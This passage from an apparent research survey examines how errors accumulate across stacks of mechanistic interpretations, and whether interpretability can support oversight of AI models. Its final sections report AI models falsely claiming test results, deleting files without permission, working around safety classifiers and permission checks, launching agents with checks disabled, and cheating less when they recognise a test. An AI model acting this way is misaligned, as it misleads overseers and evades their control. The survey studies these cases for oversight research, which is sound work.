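Reconstruction error also builds up from layer to layer. In the full replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder's output for that of every MLP block. Each layer then receives input already distorted by earlier reconstructions, which the transcoder was not trained on. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the small model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. If each of the transcoder's 17 layers had the same independent chance of causing a mismatch, a 4% chance per layer would be enough to produce this result.

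To explain a single prompt, the researchers use a local replacement model, which adds the missing part of each layer's output back in as a constant and holds the attention pattern at its original values. This guarantees that its output on that prompt equals the network's, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers disturbed the activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The difference between the two effects was about 0.6 times as long as the effect itself.

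The mismatch grew over the following layers, gradually in the direction of the effect but sometimes catastrophically in its size. Larger transcoders made larger errors in size, even though they reconstructed activations more accurately. Lower error at each layer therefore did not lead to lower error many layers later.

Attribution graphs show the same build-up. Whatever the features fail to reconstruct appears in the graph as an error node, which affects later features but is itself unexplained. On one prompt, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, but only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%.

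The two methods lose nearly the same share at each step, but the second takes more steps. In one example, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Keeping 0.80 at every step would leave 0.60 after 2.3 steps, and keeping 0.78 would leave 0.40 after 3.7 steps. Both results are close to the measured scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

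Shorter paths can also misrepresent the network's mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. The longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The shorter graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so it gets the mechanism wrong if the network really works that way.

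### Amplification and damping

How fast these errors build up depends on K, the factor by which each layer multiplies the error it receives. The evidence on K is mixed.

Some disturbances should fade as the residual stream grows. Heimersheim and Turner found that the stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in several families of language models. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so a disturbance that is passed along unchanged makes up a smaller and smaller share of what later layers receive. If the stream grew by 5% per layer, that share would fall to 44% of its starting value after 17 layers.

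The same growth would also drown out information the network needs, so the network has to keep renewing it. Ameisen and colleagues see this in chains like the seven-step Copenhagen path, where similar features activate each other in sequence. Such a chain would presumably also strengthen an error that resembled the signal.

The local replacement model holds the rescaling factors constant, and the researchers suspect that this is why it misestimates the size of effects so badly. If they are right, the model is unreliable for estimating how strongly the real network amplifies a disturbance.

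Inactive parts of a network might also switch on to compensate for damage. To check, the researchers switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted, and few features with a large predicted influence had no effect. This suggests that compensation was uncommon, but the test held nearby MLP outputs fixed, which left little room for it.

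A single value of K may not exist. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steered towards different tasks separately but towards an unrelated task when added together. If networks responded in proportion to a disturbance, increasing a vector's strength would only increase the same effect. These vectors may not be typical, since Hewitt trained them to behave this way, but they show that a K measured with small disturbances can be wrong for larger ones.

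### Using neurons instead of learned features

Work from late 2026 removes a level from the stack by interpreting the network's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in one open model have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change but calls the audit preliminary. The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

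In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would typically lower that probability by about 6%.

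This looks much better than a replacement model that agrees with the original half the time, but the tests used different models and measures. The simplified network also keeps many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The smallest model in the Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched an MLP block that processes every token, and counting it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

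Haiku's transcoder, by comparison, used 235 features per token. Using neurons instead of features appears to make the first step more accurate, but it leaves far more to discard in later steps.

### Pruning the graph

Even with sparse features, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues track this with the completeness score, which was 80% in the earlier example. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, one of 55 nodes (the default setting) scored 0.70, and one of 27 nodes scored 0.58.

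The score does not cover anything the method excludes from the start. The method takes the attention pattern as given, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" back to the option marked B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

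The error also varies widely between prompts. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal. The average error on ordinary text is a poor guide to a prompt like this, just as the average over all valve settings was a poor guide to emergency shut-downs at the pumping station.

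### Labels and groups

Researchers can mislabel a real feature. Addition is a rare case where they can check their labels, because they can record a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from text examples alone. They had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect labels for vaguer concepts, such as types of refusal, to be much worse.

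Tigges and colleagues tested neuron labels by using them to make predictions. An AI agent experimented on each neuron and wrote a short descriptive label. Using only the label, a second model judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That figure can overstate a label's accuracy if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the second model errs 5% of the time in each direction and the neuron fires in one passage in a hundred. Only about 16% of the passages the model picks out would then make the neuron fire.

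In a second, more demanding test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's stronger activations, token by token. Removing the neuron had caused damage, and the simulated values undid 73% of the part that the method could have undone.

Most labels describe what makes a unit fire, but the next level of the stack depends on what the unit does when it fires, so even an accurate label can describe the wrong thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An earlier automatic label, based on what activates the neuron, does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

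*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Grouping features adds another level of abstraction. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so the label "say 'during'" describes a group of features rather than a single one. They form such groups by hand to suit the question they are studying, and no automatic method covered every case they needed. As with merging near-equivalent states, two careful people could group the same features differently.

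The researchers did not measure how much of the network's behaviour the grouped diagrams explain. The diagrams leave out features that the behaviour depends on but the researchers consider uninteresting, such as those for "this is a maths problem".

### Testing a stated algorithm

The top level of the stack is a claim about how the network solves a task. Ameisen and colleagues concluded that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel pathways, some for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The broad account of separate pathways fits both results, but the more exact account of the last digit fits only the first.

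Interchange intervention accuracy makes such tests systematic. Suppose a network has to complete "Juana and Kristi sat at the bar. Kristi gave a mango to". The right answer is Juana. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine a simple algorithm for this task. Its one inner variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the algorithm then outputs the other name. A single trial has three steps:

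1. Run the network on this sentence and on a second one, in which the first person named is the giver.
2. Copy the activations that supposedly hold the variable from the second run into the first.
3. Compare the answers. With its variable changed, the algorithm now outputs Kristi, so the network should too.

The score is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm agree.

An explanation can get a perfect score with the wrong algorithm because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, the test checks only the final output and not the variables in between. In one of their examples, an incorrect explanation makes m 50% too high but still gets every output right. When m in each model is replaced with that model's own value from a run with another input, the two outputs still match, so the explanation scores 100%. The Causal Abstraction Error can catch the mistake because it sets m to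 the same number in both models. With m = 6, the system gives m + 3 = 9 and the explanation gives ⅔m + 3 = 7.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

To find a variable before copying it, researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates so that one block of coordinates holds the variable. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

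Each input produces a different pattern of activations, so the pattern identifies the input. After a swap, the coordinates combine parts of two runs. A flexible enough map can use them to carry out the algorithm itself, so the network only has to output the answer. The map converts the coordinates into activations that produce that answer, and the theorem's conditions guarantee that such activations exist.

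In practice, flexible maps did better than the theorem requires. Sutter and colleagues aligned the name-completion algorithm with language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. When the models had random weights and could not do the task at all, the score was still 100% at every size. In a separate task, comparing pairs of inputs, a small untrained network scored over 80%. One algorithm for that task stayed near 50% under every type of map, which the researchers attribute to their maps' limited capacity.

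Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their score on the name-completion task rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, but it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task.

A link can therefore have zero measured error and still explain nothing. The smoking model that collapsed every variable to a constant also had zero error, but it was obviously empty. Here the algorithm looks like a real explanation, and the problem is in the map between the network and the algorithm.

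Limiting the complexity of each map does not stop a stack of maps from becoming flexible enough to fit anything. On the largest model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect score at every stage of training, whereas maps of one or two layers did so only as training advanced. Four two-layer maps applied one after another can do anything an eight-layer map of the same width can.

### Which maps should count

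Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks became common. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers proposed requiring that the system divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this response with causal abstraction. In the strict form, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own separate set of variables in the network. Their example is a small network that compares the first two of its four inputs, compares the last two, and then checks whether the comparisons agree. The variable "the first two inputs are equal" corresponds to two units in the first hidden layer, and it is true when both units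 have the same value. The map from the units to this variable only has to compare two numbers, and the network's weights plainly show that the units react to differences between the inputs.

Geiger and colleagues accept that looser rules about maps can allow too many claims about what a network represents. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful way to approach the question, meaning that an explanation should hold for cases that were not used to find it.

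One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. The flexible map scored poorly on the test sentences when they used different names from the training sentences. But when both sets used the same names, flexible maps scored perfectly on unseen sentences even for random networks, so the new cases have to differ in kind from the training cases.

Neither side offers a general rule for choosing the map. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is good reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Hewitt warns against relying on that assumption.

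### The error of a whole stack

No study appears to have measured the composite error of a full stack, from activations to a stated algorithm or motive. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated several links separately and left better methods for evaluating features, groups and graphs together to future research. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that the same team had shifted away from decomposing whole networks, towards work that could help with safety within 18 months and descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction.

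The existing figures cannot simply be added, because they measure different things on different models and prompts. The 11.5% reconstruction error is a comparison of vector lengths, the 50% match is a share of tokens, 0.72 is a rank correlation, and 95% is a judge's accuracy.

The simulation test by Tigges and colleagues comes closest to measuring combined error. It turns a neuron's activations into a written description, uses the description to simulate the activations, and measures their effect on the network. The 73% figure therefore includes the losses in both directions. But the test covers one neuron at a time, and errors in thousands of descriptions could add up, cancel or amplify one another.

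An end-to-end check should be easier for a neural network than for most ground models, since researchers can run the network as often as they like and change any activation. The top of the stack is harder to check because an explanation such as "The model refuses because it recognises a harmful request" does not specify what the network will output after a given intervention. Researchers would first have to turn the explanation into a model that gives a probability for each output. They could then compare all the levels by the total variation distance between their predicted outputs. The worst-case distances add from link to link if they cover every intervention the next level can require.

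## Proving a model's behaviour from an interpretation of it

If an interpretation correctly describes how a network works, it should be possible to use it to prove that the network performs well without running the network on every input. Wherever the interpretation is wrong or incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst case, which weakens the guarantee. The errors in all the parts are therefore combined into one number that measures how closely the whole explanation matches the ground model.

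Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 parameters. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

The models all work in much the same way. The attention head divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number smaller by 1. The head then raises each number's score as the answer in proportion to the attention that number gets, so the model usually outputs the largest. A direct path also carries the last number to the output, but it has little effect.

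### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.

A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (12, 60, 45, 30), these include (12, 60, 12, 30) and (45, 60, 45, 30). The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. If the model gets all the simpler sequences right, it must also get the original right.

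The shortest proofs bound the attention, the copying and the direct path separately, and no step involves three numbers together. Some also replace parts of the model with simpler approximations.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Average accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Up to three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
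| The same, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest error bounds | 2 million | 28.3% |

The first shortcut reduces the work by a factor of four million and loses less than five percentage points. The next reduces it by a factor of only 16 and loses another 25 points. The last two rows barely reduce the total, because the researchers found no shortcut for checking the copying, which takes up most of the remaining work.

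Shortcuts matter more for longer inputs. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than it took to train GPT-3. The three-number proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

The method gives a valid bound whatever interpretation someone supplies, so a wrong interpretation weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. A tight bound alone doesn't show understanding, because brute force also gives a perfectly tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses the tightness of the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity. A very complicated map from network to algorithm, like those that gave perfect scores on random networks, would make the proof longer.

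### Worst cases that never occur together

Suppose two parts of a model both depend on the last number. When that number is small, the first part adds 5 to the right answer's lead and the second subtracts 5. When it is large, they do the opposite. The two effects always cancel, but bounding the parts separately means assuming −5 from each, or −10 in total, which no input produces.

When we know the pattern, we can remove most of this slack. Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. In the two-number proof, this raised the proven accuracy from 35% to 70%.

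The harder case is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error, which has no known pattern to exploit. The main part of the attention scores is a product of four matrices, each of which they split into a simple part and a leftover that looks like noise. Multiplying these out gives 36 terms, of which 35 contain at least one simple part and take little compute to calculate exactly. The last term is the product of the four leftovers.

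A small example shows why this term causes trouble. Take two leftover matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1, 0; 0, 0.1]

B = [0.1, 0; 0, 1]

The matrix A keeps the first coordinate of a vector and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the matrix B does the reverse. Each can leave a vector's length unchanged but can't increase it, so multiplying their worst cases gives a bound of 1 on how much the product AB can scale a vector's length. But AB shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length, because each matrix shrinks the coordinate that the other keeps. For the longer product ABAB, the true factor is 0.01 and the bound is still 1.

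The zeros make the pattern obvious here. When the leftovers are noisy, the researchers know of no way to find out how the matrices fit together except to multiply them, and a short proof has to avoid that multiplication.

For one of the trained models, they compared several bounds on how much the leftover term can change the difference between two attention scores:

| Method | Largest possible change |
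|---|---|
| Multiply the four leftovers and read off the answer | 1.85 |
| Best method that avoids multiplying out all four | 5.67 |
| Multiply them and use the most that the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each leftover can stretch a vector and multiply the four figures | 43 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four leftovers | 2,732 |

The overall size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which takes very little computation. These figures can be measured in steps, where one step is the increase of about 7 in a number's attention score when the number goes up by 1. The true error is about a quarter of a step. A bound of 43 allows an error of six steps, and a bound of 2,732 allows about 390, although the whole range of numbers, from 0 to 63, spans only 63 steps.

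Another method that takes little compute gave a bound of 97. Using it for the attention scores accounts for the drop from 61% to 28% in the last two rows of the earlier table.

All this happens within a single layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up from one layer to the next. If so, a short proof about a deep network could be vacuous even when the network's actual errors are small and mostly cancel.

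### How far the proofs reach

The next networks to get such proofs also had a single hidden layer. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

The proof first builds an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that a single run shows how far the right answer leads the others on every pair. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. On any pair where the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

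Proving a guarantee from the interpretation took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds by brute force. Of 100 trained networks, 45 got a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy, but about half got a guarantee of 0%. Many of the networks that failed did not have the structure that the interpretation describes. Among the 55 networks that did, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

An earlier interpretation of the same task gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues accept that it describes real properties of the neurons but say that it leaves too much unspecified. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an interpretation and a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against it, because the proof may have used looser estimates than necessary. They also tested the earlier interpretation by intervening on a network that it could not describe. The results were in the same direction as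 those its proponents had reported, so such interventions gave it little support.

Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face. They found that the neurons approximate an integral, and used this to bound the error without checking every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues build on this work.

The full-model bounds become vacuous in a 33-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a proof for this model from a crosscoder, a single set of features that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. The proof's error bound follows the general recursion for chains, with layers in place of links and a separate K for each layer.

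Each layer adds error partly because a neuron responds to several features together. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature were present and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only 30% of the total strength of the features acting on a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. Even so, the bounds are informative only for a single MLP layer.

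Larger models have guarantees for individual layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the difference between a layer and the sparse autoencoder or transcoder that replaces it. The bounds cover a continuous region of activations around a sentence and versions of it that use synonyms. Most of their results are for GPT-2, but they also verified replacements for layers of Llama 3.2 1B.

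Ladner and Althoff proved that, for an early layer of GPT-2, no coordinate of the autoencoder's reconstruction is off by more than 1. That is a substantial error, because replacing words with synonyms can change the model's own activations by as much. The proven bounds were larger for later layers. The largest errors they actually found also grew, so looser proofs can't be the only reason. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind cut its bound by about 90%. Yet in the retrained versions, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording. The researchers attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

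These guarantees combine into a proof about the whole model only if every activation that one layer can produce falls within the region that the next layer's guarantee covers. The regions are currently too small, by a factor of five at layer 6 of GPT-2. The regions are also based on sampled activations, so they may miss some that the sentence variants could produce. This is a worst-case version of the mismatch between interventions at the pumping station.

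Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtain guarantees for whole networks, but only near chosen inputs. They look for a circuit, a small part of an image-recognition network that gives nearly the same output as the full network. A verification program takes the network and the circuit as one combined model with a shared input, and bounds the difference between their outputs for every image in a small region around a chosen one. It can also cover every value the left-out parts could reach on a range of inputs, instead of a few random values. Tiny changes to the image were enough to make circuits found by sampling stop matching the full network.

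### Estimating the typical error

Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case guarantees might get around structureless error. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes heuristic arguments. These arguments assume that the parts of a system are unrelated unless a connection between them has been found.

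For the product of the four leftover matrices, assuming that their directions are unrelated gives a much closer estimate of the size than the worst-case bound does. The bound is 1,932, the product of the four overall sizes. Vectors passing from one matrix to the next have 32 coordinates, so if the directions are unrelated, each of the three multiplications typically makes the result smaller than the bound by a factor of √32. This gives an estimate of 10.7, and the true size is about 12.

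The estimate is slightly too low, so it is not a bound, and in other cases it can be much further off. In the two-by-two example, the same rule gives 0.71 for both AB, whose true size is 0.14, and A times A, whose true size is 1.00, because it uses only the sizes of the matrices and ignores how they line up.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that heuristic arguments could apply even where a network has no short explanation that people could understand. They might also help with failures that are too rare to find with a reasonable number of samples.

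*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents ARC's most concrete result so far, a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. More accurate versions also track higher-order statistics, which describe how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

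On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. For networks of fixed depth, the researchers prove that their best method can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used the more common ReLU.

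Depth is harder to handle. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

(number of layers / width)^k,

where k is the highest order of statistics that the method tracks. If k is 3, doubling the depth would multiply this limit by eight, and doubling the width as well would cancel the increase. Such an error would grow much more slowly with depth than a worst-case bound that multiplies at every layer.

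The theorem guarantees a small error only on average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network can be badly wrong without warning. Training also connects parts of a network in ways that random weights would not. If training teaches a network to misbehave only when several rare signals coincide, treating those signals as unrelated could greatly underestimate the risk.

We don't yet know whether such methods can work for trained networks in general. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes the conjecture that for anything we can estimate by random sampling, some method that uses the network's structure does at least as well. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls its plan to find such explanations and use them against misalignment "an ambitious bet".

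There is also no agreed test for a good heuristic argument. A proof can be checked, but a heuristic estimate can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. ARC starts from the idea that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable, because the estimator should already have corrected any error it could predict. Its researchers tried to define accuracy precisely on this basis but ran into obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments. Their *Research update* rejects that definition and leaves open what the right one is.

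## Whether a stack of interpretations can support oversight

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole large language model from an interpretation of it. Anyone who wants to use interpretations to oversee such a model, for example when deciding whether to release it, has to argue from tests of the individual links instead. The argument has five premises:

1. The overseer relies on a top-level claim, such as "this model does not deceive its users".
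2. Researchers have validated each link against the level below.
3. The measure of error adds along the chain.
4. Researchers tested each link on the cases that the next link relies on.
5. The summed bound is small enough for the decision.

If all five are true, the claim holds of the network itself, to within the summed bound.

### Making the claim precise

An overseer can't read every activation, so they have to rely on some top-level claim. But words like "deceive" are vague. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes a session in which an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it couldn't run code. When a tool converted the model's activations into text, that text described the passage as invented.

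Anthropic listed this among ten patterns of behaviour, none of which it considered a sign of significant misalignment. An overseer could accept that verdict and claim that the model has no significant misalignment, but the same evidence would refute the claim that the model never reports a test it did not run.

Researchers can measure how wrong a claim is if they state it as an upper limit on the probability of a specific event. An example is "in fewer than 1 in 10,000 coding sessions, the model reports a test it did not run".

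### Validating the links and adding their errors

Researchers have useful tests for some links, such as checking feature labels or swapping activations between runs. But a link can pass its test and still explain nothing, as the flexible maps did on networks with random weights. Established methods can also fail on a system that engineers fully understand. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor. They could observe everything in the chip but could not recover its high-level organisation with those tools. Researchers can validate a link more strongly by testing it on new kinds of cases and also checking the intermediate variables and the parts that the explanation leaves out.

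The errors add only if every level also predicts probabilities, which verbal explanations rarely do. For example, in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. An overseer can't determine from this finding whether a model with this awareness will misbehave more or less often than one without it.

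An earlier experiment suggests that whether a stack of interpretations can support oversight depends on the context. For the April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. The researchers cut each session off just before that action, generated new continuations and counted the destructive ones. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" to the model's activations made destructive actions more common and reduced deliberation, while adding vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects. Features related to transgression promoted destructive actions in some contexts and inhibited them in others.

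Repeated continuations like these estimate the network's probability of an event. To complete the chain, researchers would have to turn their explanation into a predicted probability for each session and compare it with the estimate for that session.

### Testing on the cases that matter

Average errors add only if each link's tests match the cases it receives from the next level. This is especially hard in oversight because the most important cases are rare. A link that misses every deception can still have a tiny average error, like the pumping-station model that was wrong only about a fully shut valve.

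Testers can collect deceptive cases, or instruct a model to deceive, and report each link's error on those cases separately. The instructed cases help only if the network produces them in much the same way as uninstructed deception. Further training can also change the network, so a link that passed on one version needs retesting on the next.

### How small the errors have to be

Suppose a stack has four links, each with a total variation error of at most 0.01, which would be very accurate by present standards. The errors add up to at most 0.04, so the top model and the network can differ by up to 0.04 in the probability they assign to any event. If the top model predicts that a harmful behaviour never occurs, the network might still produce it in up to 4% of cases. The stack therefore can't rule out a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand cases.

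The four errors must add up to at most 0.0001, an average of 0.000025 per link, to rule out a difference above 1 in 10,000. If a model has a million conversations a day, a total error of 0.04 allows up to 40,000 harmful ones, compared with 100 for a total error of 0.0001.

While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, very rarely, launching other agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A stack of interpretations with a total error of 0.04 could not have shown whether the model did these things at all.

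Showing with 95% confidence that a link's disagreement rate is below p takes about 3/p trials with no disagreements. For p = 0.000025, that is 120,000 trials per link and 480,000 for the stack of four links. An end-to-end check for the harm itself needs only about 30,000 trials, because it can use the whole tolerance of 0.0001. In general, a chain of n links needs n² times as many trials as a direct check, since there are n links to test and each has only 1/n of the tolerance.

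Total variation covers every possible event, including trivial differences in wording. An overseer worried about one harm can instead measure how much each link changes the probability of that harm. These changes also add up across links, and they may be much smaller. But every level then has to predict the harm, and the target is still 0.000025 per link.

Limiting the ratio by which each link can change a probability suits rare events better. Suppose no link changes the probability of any event by more than a factor of 1.5, up or down. Four links can then change it by at most a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. If the top model puts a harm at 1 in 100,000, the network's true rate is at most about 1 in 20,000. But this condition is hard to check, because seeing such a rare event even ten times takes about a million trials. A top model that gives the harm a probability of zero meets the condition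 only if the network never causes it.

### What a bound on reward reveals about a rare harm

Many of the guarantees for decision processes limit value loss, which is measured in reward, so they don't cover harms that the reward leaves out. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for delivering parcels can have zero value loss even if it injures someone on one trip in a thousand, as long as the injuries don't slow it down.

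If the harm does reduce reward, a bound on value loss limits how often it can happen, but only weakly. If each harm lowers the robot's total discounted reward by C and brings no benefit, a value loss of at most η limits the probability of harm to η/C. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, even a harm that ends all reward from the first step onwards lowers the total by at most 100. A value loss of at most 1 would be an excellent guarantee compared with most of the earlier ones, but it would still allow this harm in up to one run in a hundred. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 requires a value-loss bound of 0.01, which requires one-step errors of about one millionth under the bound for approximate homomorphisms.

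A designer cannot improve the limit on the probability of harm by attaching a larger penalty to the harm, because a larger penalty widens the range of possible values, and the bound grows at least in proportion to that range.

Harm can also increase the reward. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 worked around its safety checks to complete the user's task. If the reward counts only completed tasks, the policy with no value loss may be the one that breaks the rules.

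It is better for the models to predict the harm itself. If the reward is 1 for each harm and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the value of a policy is the expected number of harms. A bound on the value gap for the policy the system follows then limits the error in the models' estimate of that number.

### Testing the claim directly

The chain may seem unnecessary, since a direct check needs much less data. An overseer usually knows which decision the claim has to support, so they could use the direct test that Rischel and Weichwald suggest for a known task.

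Direct tests work well for claims about behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input, and warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. A session log can show whether a model ran the test it reported, but not whether a false report was a mistake or a lie, because the words are the same in both cases. An interpretation could help distinguish the two if its links hold.

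A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment. If it is typical, a direct test that a model recognises could understate misbehaviour by a factor of about five.

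Interpretability can help show how often a model's awareness of being tested is connected to its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had an AI investigator examine audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools. A judge model found that in 43% of them, internal signs of treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so an overseer can't correct the test results for it.

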